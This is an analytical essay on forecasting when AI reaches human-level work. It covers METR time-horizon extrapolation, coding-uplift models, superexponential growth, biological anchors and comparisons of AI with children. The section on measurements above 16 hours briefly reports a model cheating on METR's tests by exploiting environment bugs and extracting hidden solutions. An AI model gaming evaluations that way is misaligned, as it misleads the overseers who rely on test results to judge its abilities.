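If the quantity is now X₀ and doubles every D months, it will reach the level X* after

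t = D × log₂(X* / X₀) months.

The forecaster has to assume that the measurement captures what matters, that growth will continue as it has, and that X* corresponds to human-level work. An error in X₀ often changes the date less than one might expect. If the true value is half the estimate, the date is only one doubling time later, whereas a doubling time twice as long as estimated doubles the whole wait.

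### METR's time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced one of the best-known measures of this kind, the 50% time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the staff measure it. They pay professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take the geometric mean of the successful completion times. For some tasks they use an expert's estimate instead. Each AI model then gets six attempts at every task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write it is

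P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is 50%.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the AI works on it. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily have an even chance of succeeding on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

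The original paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) repeated the analysis with 228 tasks instead of 170 and got different doubling times for different starting years:

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (using old results for the earliest models) |
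| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Progress looks more than twice as fast if the trend line starts in 2024 instead of 2019. Part of the speed-up since 2024 also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR switched to a new set of tasks, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, which made the line between them steeper.

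Forecasters who have all these figures still have to decide which period the future will resemble. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year but projects slower growth from 2026 or 2027. Its reason is that companies have been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, a way of training models by trial and error, and can't keep doing so once it takes up a large share of their computing budget.

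### From 16 hours to a working month

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and METR estimated its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more. A working month is about 167 hours, a twelfth of a 2,000-hour year. Getting from 16 hours to 167 takes log₂(167/16) = 3.4 doublings. These would take about 10 months if the horizon doubles every 89 days, 14 months if it doubles every four months, and 24 months if it doubles every seven months. Counting from April 2026, AI would be able to do a month-long software task by February 2027, May 2027 or March 2028.

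These dates are for a model that fails half the time. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives the same model's horizon at 80% reliability as four hours. The table shows how long it would take for the horizon to reach a working month or a working year at each reliability level.

| Target | Doublings | At 89 days | At 4 months | At 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A month, 50% success | 3.4 | 10 months | 14 months | 24 months |
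| A month, 80% success | 5.4 | 16 months | 22 months | 38 months |
| A year, 50% success | 7.0 | 20 months | 28 months | 49 months |
| A year, 80% success | 9.0 | 26 months | 36 months | 63 months |

The same measurements of one model therefore imply a wait of anywhere from ten months to more than five years. All three doubling times are defensible, and nobody knows whether completing month-long tasks with 50% success or year-long tasks with 80% success is closer to what a human programmer can do.

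Many jobs require much higher reliability than 80%. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, that model's horizon on the old tasks was 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%. Putting these two figures into the logistic formula gives a b of about 0.58 and a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, though this is only a rough indication. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could greatly change the result. METR expects the horizon at high reliability to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, since those two trends are very similar.

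### Measurements above 16 hours

METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. To measure a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't, and it is running out of tasks that models can't do. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. METR also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours and used estimates for the rest.

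The uncertainty was already large in February 2026. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). That interval spans 3.7 doublings, slightly more than the gap between 16 hours and a working month. An error that METR corrected in March had a much smaller effect. The correction lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). A 20% reduction would delay a forecast by about a month at the fastest of the three rates.

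When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment and extracting hidden solutions. Its horizon was 11.3 hours or over 270 hours, depending mainly on how METR counted those attempts. A horizon of 270 hours is already longer than a working month, while one of 11.3 hours would need another 3.9 doublings to reach it. METR considers neither figure a reliable measure of what the model can do.

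Some forecasters have tried to get around this problem by using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. Naam reports a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the index. The AI Futures Project puts current growth at 15 points a year, which by that rule implies a doubling every four months. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used a similar index kept by Anthropic to estimate that the most powerful available models could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. His estimate is more recent than METR's but less direct, because it assumes that the old relationship between the index and the horizon still holds at lengths METR can't measure well.

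### Software tasks and real work

Even an accurately measured time horizon of one working month wouldn't show that AI can replace an employee for a month. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Like new hires, the people METR times have little or no background on the task, so they take longer than an employee who knows the project. AI also does much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks whether it passes a test.

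Other kinds of work may lag far behind software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends but very different horizons in areas such as self-driving and using a computer through its ordinary interface. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. If the horizon for some kind of work is a hundredth of the one for software, it needs another 6.6 doublings to reach software's current level. That takes about 19 months at the 89-day rate and nearly four years at the seven-month rate. A date for full automation of labor would have to use the horizon for the slowest occupation, which nobody has measured.

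Naam argues that the charts are misleading even about AI research itself. Using data that OpenAI and Google published on how often AI succeeds at tasks inside the companies, he found a horizon at 80% reliability of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had adjusted OpenAI's figure upward to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Estimates from the ECI were 41 times as high for Google and 33 times as high for OpenAI.

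A constant 33-fold gap would only delay the date by 15 months (five doublings at the 89-day rate). Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing. OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than it would have on METR's trend. If that continues, no fixed correction to the METR chart will give the right date.

But the internal data also have a weakness, because the companies' researchers choose which tasks to give AI. If they give it harder and vaguer tasks as it improves, its success rate will rise more slowly than its ability. METR avoids this by giving every model the same tasks, although those tasks are tidier than real ones. Naam's figures are therefore better evidence of how much work AI can take over in a company today, and METR's of whether the models are improving.

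In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) assume a doubling time of about three months and conclude that by mid-2028 AI will be able to do tasks that take experts several months. This is more cautious than METR's data require, since starting from 16 hours in April 2026, that rate gives tasks of almost four working years. Their conclusion would therefore still hold if the horizon were several times shorter than METR's, though probably not if it were 33 times shorter.

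### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project uses a more elaborate model to forecast when its automated coder will arrive. The central quantity is effective compute, which combines the computing power used to train an AI system with improvements in software. If a new method halves the computing power needed to reach a given ability, effective compute doubles without any new chips. In the model, AI also speeds up the research that produces such methods, so progress accelerates.

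The forecasters still have to decide how much effective compute an automated coder needs. At first they based this only on METR's time horizon. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had shortened the horizon he thought necessary, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. This removes 1.6 doublings, or six to seven months at the doubling times of 4 and 4.5 months in the same update. His median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, so over a third of that move could have come from his changed opinion about the threshold.

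By August the AI Futures Project had concluded that this method had "huge weaknesses". It was unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. The staff added two methods, one based on the leading AI company's revenue and one based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. For revenue, they assume tenfold growth for every 15 points on the ECI and guess how much a company will be earning when it has an automated coder.

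They prefer uplift and give it the most weight. In its simple version, the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 doubles at a fixed rate. If u₀ is the uplift today and u* is the uplift at which an automated coder arrives, the wait is

t = D × log₂[(u* − 1) / (u₀ − 1)].

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. This gives 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

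| Uplift today | Doubling time | Uplift required | Months from August 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 | September 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 | April 2030 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

The date depends little on the required uplift, which is an advantage over using the time horizon. The least certain input is today's uplift. Anthropic's employees put it at 4 in a survey, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its result was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Using the bottom of METR's range instead of the survey figure changes the date by two and a half years.

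The doubling time is also based on little evidence. In surveys of Anthropic employees, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 doubled about every two months. The staff lengthened this to 3.5 months because the newer model was unusually good for its release date, and Kokotajlo chose 5 months. The 1.25 was the median answer from a group chosen for heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4 was a geometric mean, so some of the apparent growth may come from differences in who was surveyed and how their answers were summarized.

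Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. This agreement should count for less than agreement among three independent forecasts, because the same people chose the numbers for each method. The staff acknowledge that they may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their views, and Lifland saw the results of the simple uplift model before he chose his own uplift figures.

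The forecasters then adjust the results by hand. The model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought these estimates were overconfident, so he lowered them to 60% and 80%. Lifland moved his dates later, partly because a shortage of training data could slow progress.

In November all of them moved their dates much earlier, after METR's investigation at Anthropic. METR estimated that the pace of progress had doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is about 2^0.8. The same formula gives 1.2 and 2.4 for the ends of METR's range.

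They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Such an AI could almost certainly do the coding too, so the forecast implies an automated coder by the end of 2027, at least two years earlier than Lifland's August median of January 2030.

Moving a forecast this far on one estimate is risky, especially when outsiders can't see most of the evidence. METR itself says that Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power isn't the cause. If Imas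 and Garicano are right, Anthropic would have to keep increasing its spending to maintain the pace, and a model that attributes most of the acceleration to AI will give dates too early.

### Faster-than-exponential growth

In exponential growth every doubling takes the same time, whereas in superexponential growth each doubling is shorter than the last. The timeline model published with *AI 2027* included a superexponential option in which each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes D months, then all the doublings together take

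D + 0.9D + 0.81D + … = D / (1 − 0.9) = 10D.

With a first doubling of four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. The difference from exponential growth is small at first. Going from 16 hours to a working month takes 12 months instead of 14, and reaching a working year takes 21 instead of 28. But reaching ten thousand working years takes 35 months instead of 81. If the horizon were one second today instead of 16 hours, it would still become infinite after 40 months.

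*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by the physicist and blogger known as titotal, argues that the superexponential curve has little evidence behind it, fits the historical data badly, and makes the result far too insensitive to what AI could do at the start. The arithmetic above supports the last point. The forecast hardly changes when the starting horizon is cut from 16 hours to one second, so it depends very little on METR's measurements.

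METR's own analysis supports part of the objection too. Its staff compared several curves for models released from 2019 to March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbolic curve, which also becomes infinite at a finite date. The doubling time has since shortened, which suggests that the curve may be steepening, but noise in recent measurements makes it hard to tell.

In his reply, Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model, but defended the idea of superexponential growth. An AI that can do tasks of any length has an infinite horizon, and an exponential curve never reaches infinity. So if such an AI is possible, growth has to become faster than exponential at some point. It may also be harder to go from one-day tasks to two-day tasks than from one-month tasks to two-month tasks, because an AI that can plan and correct its own work for a month may need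 few new skills to do so for two.

This is a good argument that the curve will steepen eventually, but it doesn't show when, or that each doubling will be 10% shorter than the last. The forecasters seem to have accepted much of the practical criticism. They wrote in August 2026 that disagreement about superexponential growth can lead to "vastly different predictions", which was one of their reasons for preferring coding uplift. Lifland noted that the old model had given December 2028 for a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone. He had chosen 2030 because he suspected the model had unknown flaws, and he now thinks 2030 was closer.

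Growth could also become superexponential because AI improves AI. Chan and colleagues model this for the period after AI has taken over all AI research. They write A for the quality of AI software and assume that the research workforce grows in proportion to it. Then

dA/dt = c × A^(λ − β + 1),

where λ measures how much extra researchers help and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β. Historical data give average estimates of 1.40 and 1.01, so each doubling of A takes 76% as long as the last, and the pace of progress rises tenfold in about a year and a half.

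In two of the three areas of AI research behind these estimates, the plausible range for the ratio λ/β includes values below 1, which would mean that progress slows down. Chan and colleagues also ignore shortages of computing power and data in this calculation. Like the model titotal criticizes, their equation predicts infinite progress in a finite time. They say this is impossible because chip speeds are limited and researchers have to solve some problems in sequence.

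### Biological anchors

Before there were useful measurements of what AI could do at work, forecasters often compared AI with the brain. The best-known example is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She forecast the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution.

Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train such an AI with 2020 methods. She used several biological comparisons, or anchors, ranging from the computation a human brain does between birth and adulthood to the computation done by all nervous systems over evolutionary history. She weighted these estimates by how plausible she found them. Then she projected how fast computing would get cheaper, algorithms would improve and budgets would grow, and calculated when somebody could afford the training.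 Her median was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

Cotra's calculation has the same form as extrapolating time horizons, but the threshold was far more uncertain. The lowest and highest anchors differed by more than fifteen orders of magnitude, or about fifty doublings. The date therefore depended heavily on the weights given to the anchors, which she had to choose by judgement.

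The AI Futures model still uses effective compute, but bases the requirement on AI's coding performance instead of biology. Cotra has also changed her approach. In Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, she starts from METR's findings at Anthropic and writes that, if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" gives superintelligence within a year. The newer methods have the advantage of starting from something observable, but they can still give conflicting answers about what AI is doing today, as the estimates of coding uplift show.

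### Models compared with surveys

A model makes it easier to see why two people disagree. When one ESPAI respondent gives 2035 for HLMI and another gives 2080, nobody can tell from the dates whether they disagree about algorithms, money or the meaning of "every task". Two people who use the uplift model can compare their three numbers and see which one causes most of the difference between their dates. They can also check the numbers against later evidence, long before anyone knows whether either date was right.

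A reader can mistake this clarity for accuracy. Mowshowitz points out that with exponential growth, small changes in acceleration can greatly change the predicted date. A date calculated to the nearest month may therefore be no more reliable than a researcher's guess to the nearest decade. Models also leave out whatever their builders didn't think of, whereas survey respondents can allow for wars, failed research programmes or a fall in investment without writing an equation for them. Lifland and Halstead made similar allowances when they adjusted their results by hand.

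Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent researchers test the assumptions of influential models and compare the models' predictions with what happens. They also think forecasting institutions should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. The AI Futures Project is separate from the AI companies, but its preferred method relies partly on Anthropic employees' reports of how much Anthropic's products help them.

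## What does comparing AI to an infant or child tell a forecaster?

Cotra based one of her biological anchors on the computation a human brain does between birth and adulthood. Some people want to build a machine that learns as a child does. Others use children's ages to measure AI progress, so that a model might count as a preschooler today and a university student in a few years. Cotra's anchor and the age comparison can each produce a date, but a plan to build a childlike machine can be good without implying one.

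### A machine that grows up

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed the child machine as a way to save work. He wanted a computer to imitate a person in conversation and guessed that this would take about 10⁹ binary digits of storage. He wrote about 1,000 digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his rate would need about fifty years to write that much (60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹).

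Turing suggested programming the mind of a child and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank pages, and would be easy to program. As a first approximation, he assumed the machine's education would take about as much work as a human child's.

Turing didn't say how long this would take in total, which would have been hard to work out. He expected the first child machine to be a poor one. The experimenters would have to teach it, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. If each machine needed fifteen years of teaching before anyone could judge it, four attempts in a row would take sixty years, longer than writing the adult program by hand. But they could try about fifty designs a year if a bad one became obvious within a week. Raising a human child doesn't show how many attempts a forecaster should expect,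 because parents start with a design that already works.

In *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs*, Stefik and Price (2023) describe a modern version called developmental bootstrapping, in which a machine starts with built-in abilities and uses them to learn more from objects and people. For what it should learn to do, they give the example of a toddler who leaves his blocks to open a closet door for his father, whose arms are full of presents. To do the same, a machine would have to recognise that the father wants to put the presents in the closet, that he needs a free hand to open the door, and that he will drop something if he frees one.

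In 2023, Stefik and Price reported that such projects had not yet fully reached the "Toddler Barrier", at about age two, before speech is fluent. After that comes a "Reading Barrier", where the machine has to learn from online sources and judge which of them to trust. The leading AI companies' language models learned to read without first going through a toddler's stages, so age is not a natural measure of their progress.

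Some researchers still think the child is the best model to follow. *What Children Can Teach Us About Building Better AI* (MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, 2025) quotes the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, who points out that a human child is the only known system that reliably grows into full human intelligence from less. This is a good reason to study children and shows that such growth is possible, but forecasters can't infer from it how long engineers will take to reproduce that growth.

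### Ages as dates

The argument that turns a child's age into a date has three premises:

1. AI now performs like a child of age n.
2. AI matures at a known rate of r years of childhood per calendar year.
3. AI will keep maturing in this way until it is like an adult, and that counts as human-level.

If adulthood begins at 18, the wait is

(18 − n) / r years.

An AI that performs like a 12-year-old and matures by three years every year would be an adult in two years.

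*Human Level AI*, a Foresight Institute blog post apparently from around 2010, contains a simple version of this comparison. It discusses a prediction of human-level AI by 2025 and says that if someone already had the equivalent of a two-year-old, they would have the equivalent of a sixteen-year-old by then. That is fourteen years of growth in about fifteen calendar years, so r is close to 1. The post gives no reason why a computer should mature at the speed of a human child.

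The forecast was also conditional, and it can't be scored because nobody had an AI equivalent to a two-year-old in 2010. By 2023, before the forecast's sixteen-year-old was due, OpenAI's GPT-4 was doing better than most high-school students on their exams. But these results don't support the forecast's reasoning, because GPT-4 hadn't grown out of an AI equivalent to a two-year-old. The writer recognised this weakness and left open whether the AI of 2025 would learn and grow as a two-year-old does.

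*From GPT-4 to AGI*, a 2024 essay in the *Situational Awareness* series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, compares GPT-2 (2019) to a preschooler, GPT-3 (2020) to an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 (2023) to a smart high-schooler. He estimates that the models advanced roughly three times as fast as a child develops. He argues that another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 by the end of 2027 would probably produce models that can outperform PhDs and the best experts in a field.

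The rate is about right for the ages he chose. If the preschooler is 4 and the high-schooler is 17, AI matured 13 years in four years, so r is 3.25. But a preschooler could be 3 or 5 and a high-schooler 14 or 18, so r could be anywhere from 2.25 to 3.75.

At 3.25 human years per calendar year, AI's equivalent age rises from 17 in 2023 to 30 in 2027, a plausible age for someone with a PhD. It would then reach 43 in 2031 and 56 in 2035. These later ages are useless as measures of ability, because a 56-year-old doesn't surpass a 43-year-old the way a high-schooler surpasses a preschooler. The scale therefore stops working just as AI reaches the level Aschenbrenner is trying to forecast.

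His date depends mainly on effective compute, which he estimates grew by a factor of between 10^4.5 and 10^6 from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He expects it to grow by a further factor of between 10^3 and 10^6 by the end of 2027. He uses the ages to describe what the extra compute will achieve. On the figures above, each tenfold increase added between 2.2 and 2.9 years, so the increase he expects would add between 6.5 and 17 years. The 17-year-old would then be between 24 and 34. Even the low end is old enough for a university graduate, so the forecast looks safe provided that each tenfold increase keeps adding as many years as before.

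Aschenbrenner calls the comparison "difficult and flawed" and says that GPT-4's abilities are uneven. He also says that GPT-2's writing would have been impressive for a preschooler, which is different from saying that GPT-2 could do what preschoolers do. GPT-2 could barely count to five, a task many preschoolers manage, yet it could write a paragraph about the American Civil War that no preschooler could.

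### One age for many abilities

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at checkers or intelligence tests more easily than they could match one-year-olds at seeing and moving. One explanation is that sight and walking evolved over millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. People find seeing easy because the brain does the hard part unconsciously.

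AI has often gained abilities in the reverse of the order in which children do. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. Yet, as Aschenbrenner notes, a decade before GPT-4 AI models could barely identify simple pictures of cats and dogs, which most two-year-olds can do.

A child's age is a useful summary of their abilities because those abilities develop together. If a teacher hears that a sixteen-year-old boy has passed an algebra exam, she can safely assume that he can also open a door, carry a box and notice when his father needs help. But if a language model passes the same exam, she can't assume that it could do any of these things, even with a robot body.

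Suppose an AI performs like a 17-year-old on exams, an 8-year-old at planning a day's errands and a 2-year-old at clearing a table. Its average age is 9, which describes none of these abilities. At 3.25 years of growth per year, it would reach the level of an 18-year-old in about four months on exams, three years at planning errands and five years at clearing a table. The later dates assume that household robots improve as fast as exam scores, and Aschenbrenner's three models give no evidence of that.

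Passing the tests for one age also doesn't mean that a machine is on its way to the next. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences describes a system that an MIT team built for a US defence research agency's competition on infant common sense. The system succeeded 98% of the time on tasks based on infant development. Parents could expect a baby who did this well to be talking within a year or two, but the score gives no reason to expect the same of the system, which the team built to infer what others want and believe from their actions.

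### The order in which models learn

The comparison also assumes that AI reaches the abilities of younger children before those of older ones. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) summarises the psychologist Jean Piaget's theory that children pass through four stages. Infants begin mental activity in the first 18 months. From 2 to 7, children learn to think about things that aren't in front of them, and from 7 to 11 they can work through a situation in their heads. From 12 to 15 they learn to think abstractly and test hypotheses.

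Language models can discuss hypotheses without ever having handled an object, so they don't follow the whole sequence of child development. They might still learn in the same order as children within one area, such as vocabulary.

In *DevBench*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2024) looked for such an order in models that learn from captioned pictures. In their vocabulary task, a person hears a word such as "swordfish" and picks one of four pictures. They compared the models' pattern of answers, including mistakes, with that of 1,780 people, from three-year-olds to adults. They also tested 32 versions of one model, OpenCLIP, saved at different points in its training. The early versions answered most like younger children, and the later versions most like older children and adults.

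One would expect this if models and children learned in the same order, but it didn't happen on every task. OpenCLIP's word associations hardly changed during training, and its judgements of which objects are alike became less human. Its answers on a grammar task became more human but were still far from people's. On a scale where 0 means two sets of answers are identical, two random halves of the human group differed by 0.028, while the most human-like model differed from people by 0.576 and an untrained one by 0.908.

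The strangest result came from a task in which infants aged 4 to 14 months looked at pairs of pictures. Here a higher score means greater similarity, and two halves of the infant group scored 0.251 against each other. Compared with the infants, the trained OpenCLIP scored only 0.031, while an untrained network with random settings scored 0.246. The untrained network therefore matched the infants almost as well as they matched each other, but with only 73 infants, this is more likely to be chance than a real similarity.

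More recent studies have found little sign that language models learn words in the same order as children. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) tried to predict the age at which children learn each word from how common it is, how concrete it is and what kind of word it is. Adding the order in which language models learned the words didn't improve the prediction. The measure of fit, on which lower is better, had to fall by more than 2 to count as an improvement, but it rose by 0.66.

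The researchers also trained models on the language that individual children were exposed to, and compared the models with reports of which words each of 20 children could say. The models helped a little in predicting which words a child could say, but counting how often each word occurred worked slightly better. Once the researchers accounted for frequency, the models' advantage reversed. Children and models may therefore learn "dog" before "ibex" mostly because they encounter the word more often.

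*From Exposure to Expectation* (2026) reports something similar for Spanish. A language model's estimates of how unexpected each word is can predict how adults read, but they add almost nothing to predictions of when children learn nouns. On grammar, *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained on roughly as much language as a child hears don't yet use "a" and "the" as English-learning children do by age two or three. Only some models trained on far more text can, and it is unclear why.

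*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) takes a more favourable view, claiming "striking parallels" with children's development. It cites studies in which researchers asked models to talk like children of different ages. The models' language became more complex as the pretend age rose, with a spurt between one and two. This is weak evidence, because a model can learn to imitate a toddler's speech without developing as a child does. The review also cites a study that compared models at different points in training with human brains. The models first picked up features of language found in children, and later picked up features found only in adults. This is better evidence, because it concerns how the models themselves changed.

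A defender of the comparison could argue that it is useful even if models don't resemble children in detail, because some skills depend on others, whoever is learning them. A reader has to understand sentences before she can follow the plot of a novel, and someone who can't keep track of a plan for an hour is unlikely to manage one for a month. A forecaster could therefore use a rough common order to predict which abilities will come next, and treat the absence of the simpler skills an ability needs as a sign that it is far off.

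This is reasonable, especially for models that learn from the same kind of data. But a switch from text to video or robots could change the order, and even a reliable order doesn't give a date. Suppose every model learns skills A, B, C and D in that order, and the best one today has reached B. Reaching C could take another three months or ten years. To estimate the wait, a forecaster would have to look at when earlier models reached A and B, which doesn't require comparing them to children.

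### Children speed up

Years of childhood don't correspond to AI progress at a fixed rate, partly because children don't learn at a constant rate. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, studied vocabulary reports for 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. He treats each word as a bucket that fills a little every time the child hears it, and the child knows the word when the bucket is full.

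In his model, the odds that a child says a given word grow with her age t according to

odds ∝ t^κ.

If κ is 1, hearing a word teaches a child as much as it did when she was younger, and if κ is greater than 1, it teaches her more as she gets older. The estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3.

A child might have a 1% chance of saying a certain word at 18 months. By 36 months her age has doubled. If κ = 1, her odds double too, and the chance rises to about 2%. If κ = 11, her odds grow by a factor of 2¹¹, or 2,048, and the chance rises to about 95%.

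Frank then trained GPT-2-style language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, about as much as a three-year-old has heard. The models' κ values were around 1. He suggests that children's learning speeds up partly because their memory and processing improve, and partly because they use the words and grammar they already know to work out new ones. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before she says it, but a preschooler can hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day.

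If the same difference holds for other abilities, a given amount of extra training won't always add the same number of years to a model's age. This doesn't show that AI as a whole progresses more slowly than a child, because Frank studied small models with a fixed design, whereas companies change their designs and training methods from one model to the next. His figures for children also come from parents' reports, so some of the acceleration may reflect children finding it easier to speak.

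Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at Berkeley, argues in *A Separate Kind of Intelligence* that childhood is a protected period in which people can explore widely and playfully before they have to concentrate on particular goals, so a child isn't just an unfinished adult. Species with longer childhoods tend to have more intelligent and flexible adults. If she is right, children and adults differ partly in what they are good at, and a machine that does as well as an adult on exams may still lack something that a four-year-old has.

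A child explores first and specialises later. This would make human-level AI arrive later only if machines need a similar period of exploration and don't already have one. Machines may be able to specialise first and explore later. AlphaGo, the first AI to beat world champions at Go, began by imitating expert human games and then played millions of games against itself, which led it to a move that no human would have played. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so AlphaGo's success doesn't settle whether the same approach would work for science or running a business.

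### Choosing an analogy

People who expect slow progress can choose a different comparison. In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, Brooks likens current AI to the aeroplanes of 1910 and human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon. Aeroplanes kept improving and changed the world, but getting to the Moon required the invention of rockets, not better aeroplanes. Brooks, a roboticist who usually gives much later dates than other experts, acknowledges: "Note, I started with the beliefs, and then found an analogy that works."

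Comparing AI to a child provides no evidence about whether current methods can lead to human-level AI. Children normally grow up, so anyone who accepts the comparison has already assumed that AI will reach human level if it continues on its present course. Comparing AI to an aeroplane, which can't fly to the Moon, assumes the opposite and provides no evidence either. A forecaster needs such evidence to choose between the two comparisons.

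Survey organisers could measure how much such comparisons influence people, just as AI Impacts measures the effect of wording. They could show a random third of respondents the series from preschooler to high-schooler, another third the aeroplane and the Moon, and the rest no analogy, then ask everyone the same question about HLMI. Neither analogy contains new data, so any large difference in the dates would be a framing effect.

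### A lifetime of computation

The lifetime estimate doesn't depend on matching a model's behaviour to a child's. Suppose that the human brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A person reaches 10⁹ seconds at almost 32 years old, so the computation behind an adult mind is

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations.

If an AI could learn as efficiently as a person, this much training would be enough.

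Training GPT-4 took more computation than a human brain performs in a lifetime. The research group Epoch AI, whose estimates Aschenbrenner cites, puts it at between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ operations. A central figure of 2 × 10²⁵ equals twenty lifetimes. The table shows how long a brain performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would take to match the training computation of three models, and compares those times with the ages in Aschenbrenner's series.

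| Model | Training operations | Time for a brain | Aschenbrenner's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4 × 10²¹ | 46 days | Preschooler |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ | 9.5 years | Elementary-school pupil |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 630 years | Smart high-schooler |

The two methods give similar ages for GPT-3, probably by luck. The method based on computation puts GPT-2 at the age of a newborn and GPT-4 at several times the longest human lifespan.

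Someone who treated 10²⁴ as the requirement would have forecast human-level AI in about 2021, since GPT-3's training in 2020 used about a third of that amount and training compute for the leading models was growing about threefold a year. That forecast would have been wrong. GPT-4 later used far more than a lifetime's computation and still couldn't do every job, or even every desk job.

GPT-4 therefore shows that 10²⁴ operations aren't enough with the training method OpenAI used. They could still be enough with a better method, because a brain may learn more from each operation. The brain figure may also be too low. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁷ operations a second, a lifetime takes 10²⁶, and GPT-4's training used only a fifth of that.

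The calculation also starts at birth, when a child already has a brain shaped by evolution. Turing listed the mind's initial state separately from its education, and the lifetime estimate counts only what happens after that state. Cotra included much larger anchors partly for this reason. GPT-4 was trained with far less compute than the largest of them, so its shortcomings are little evidence of whether they are too high.

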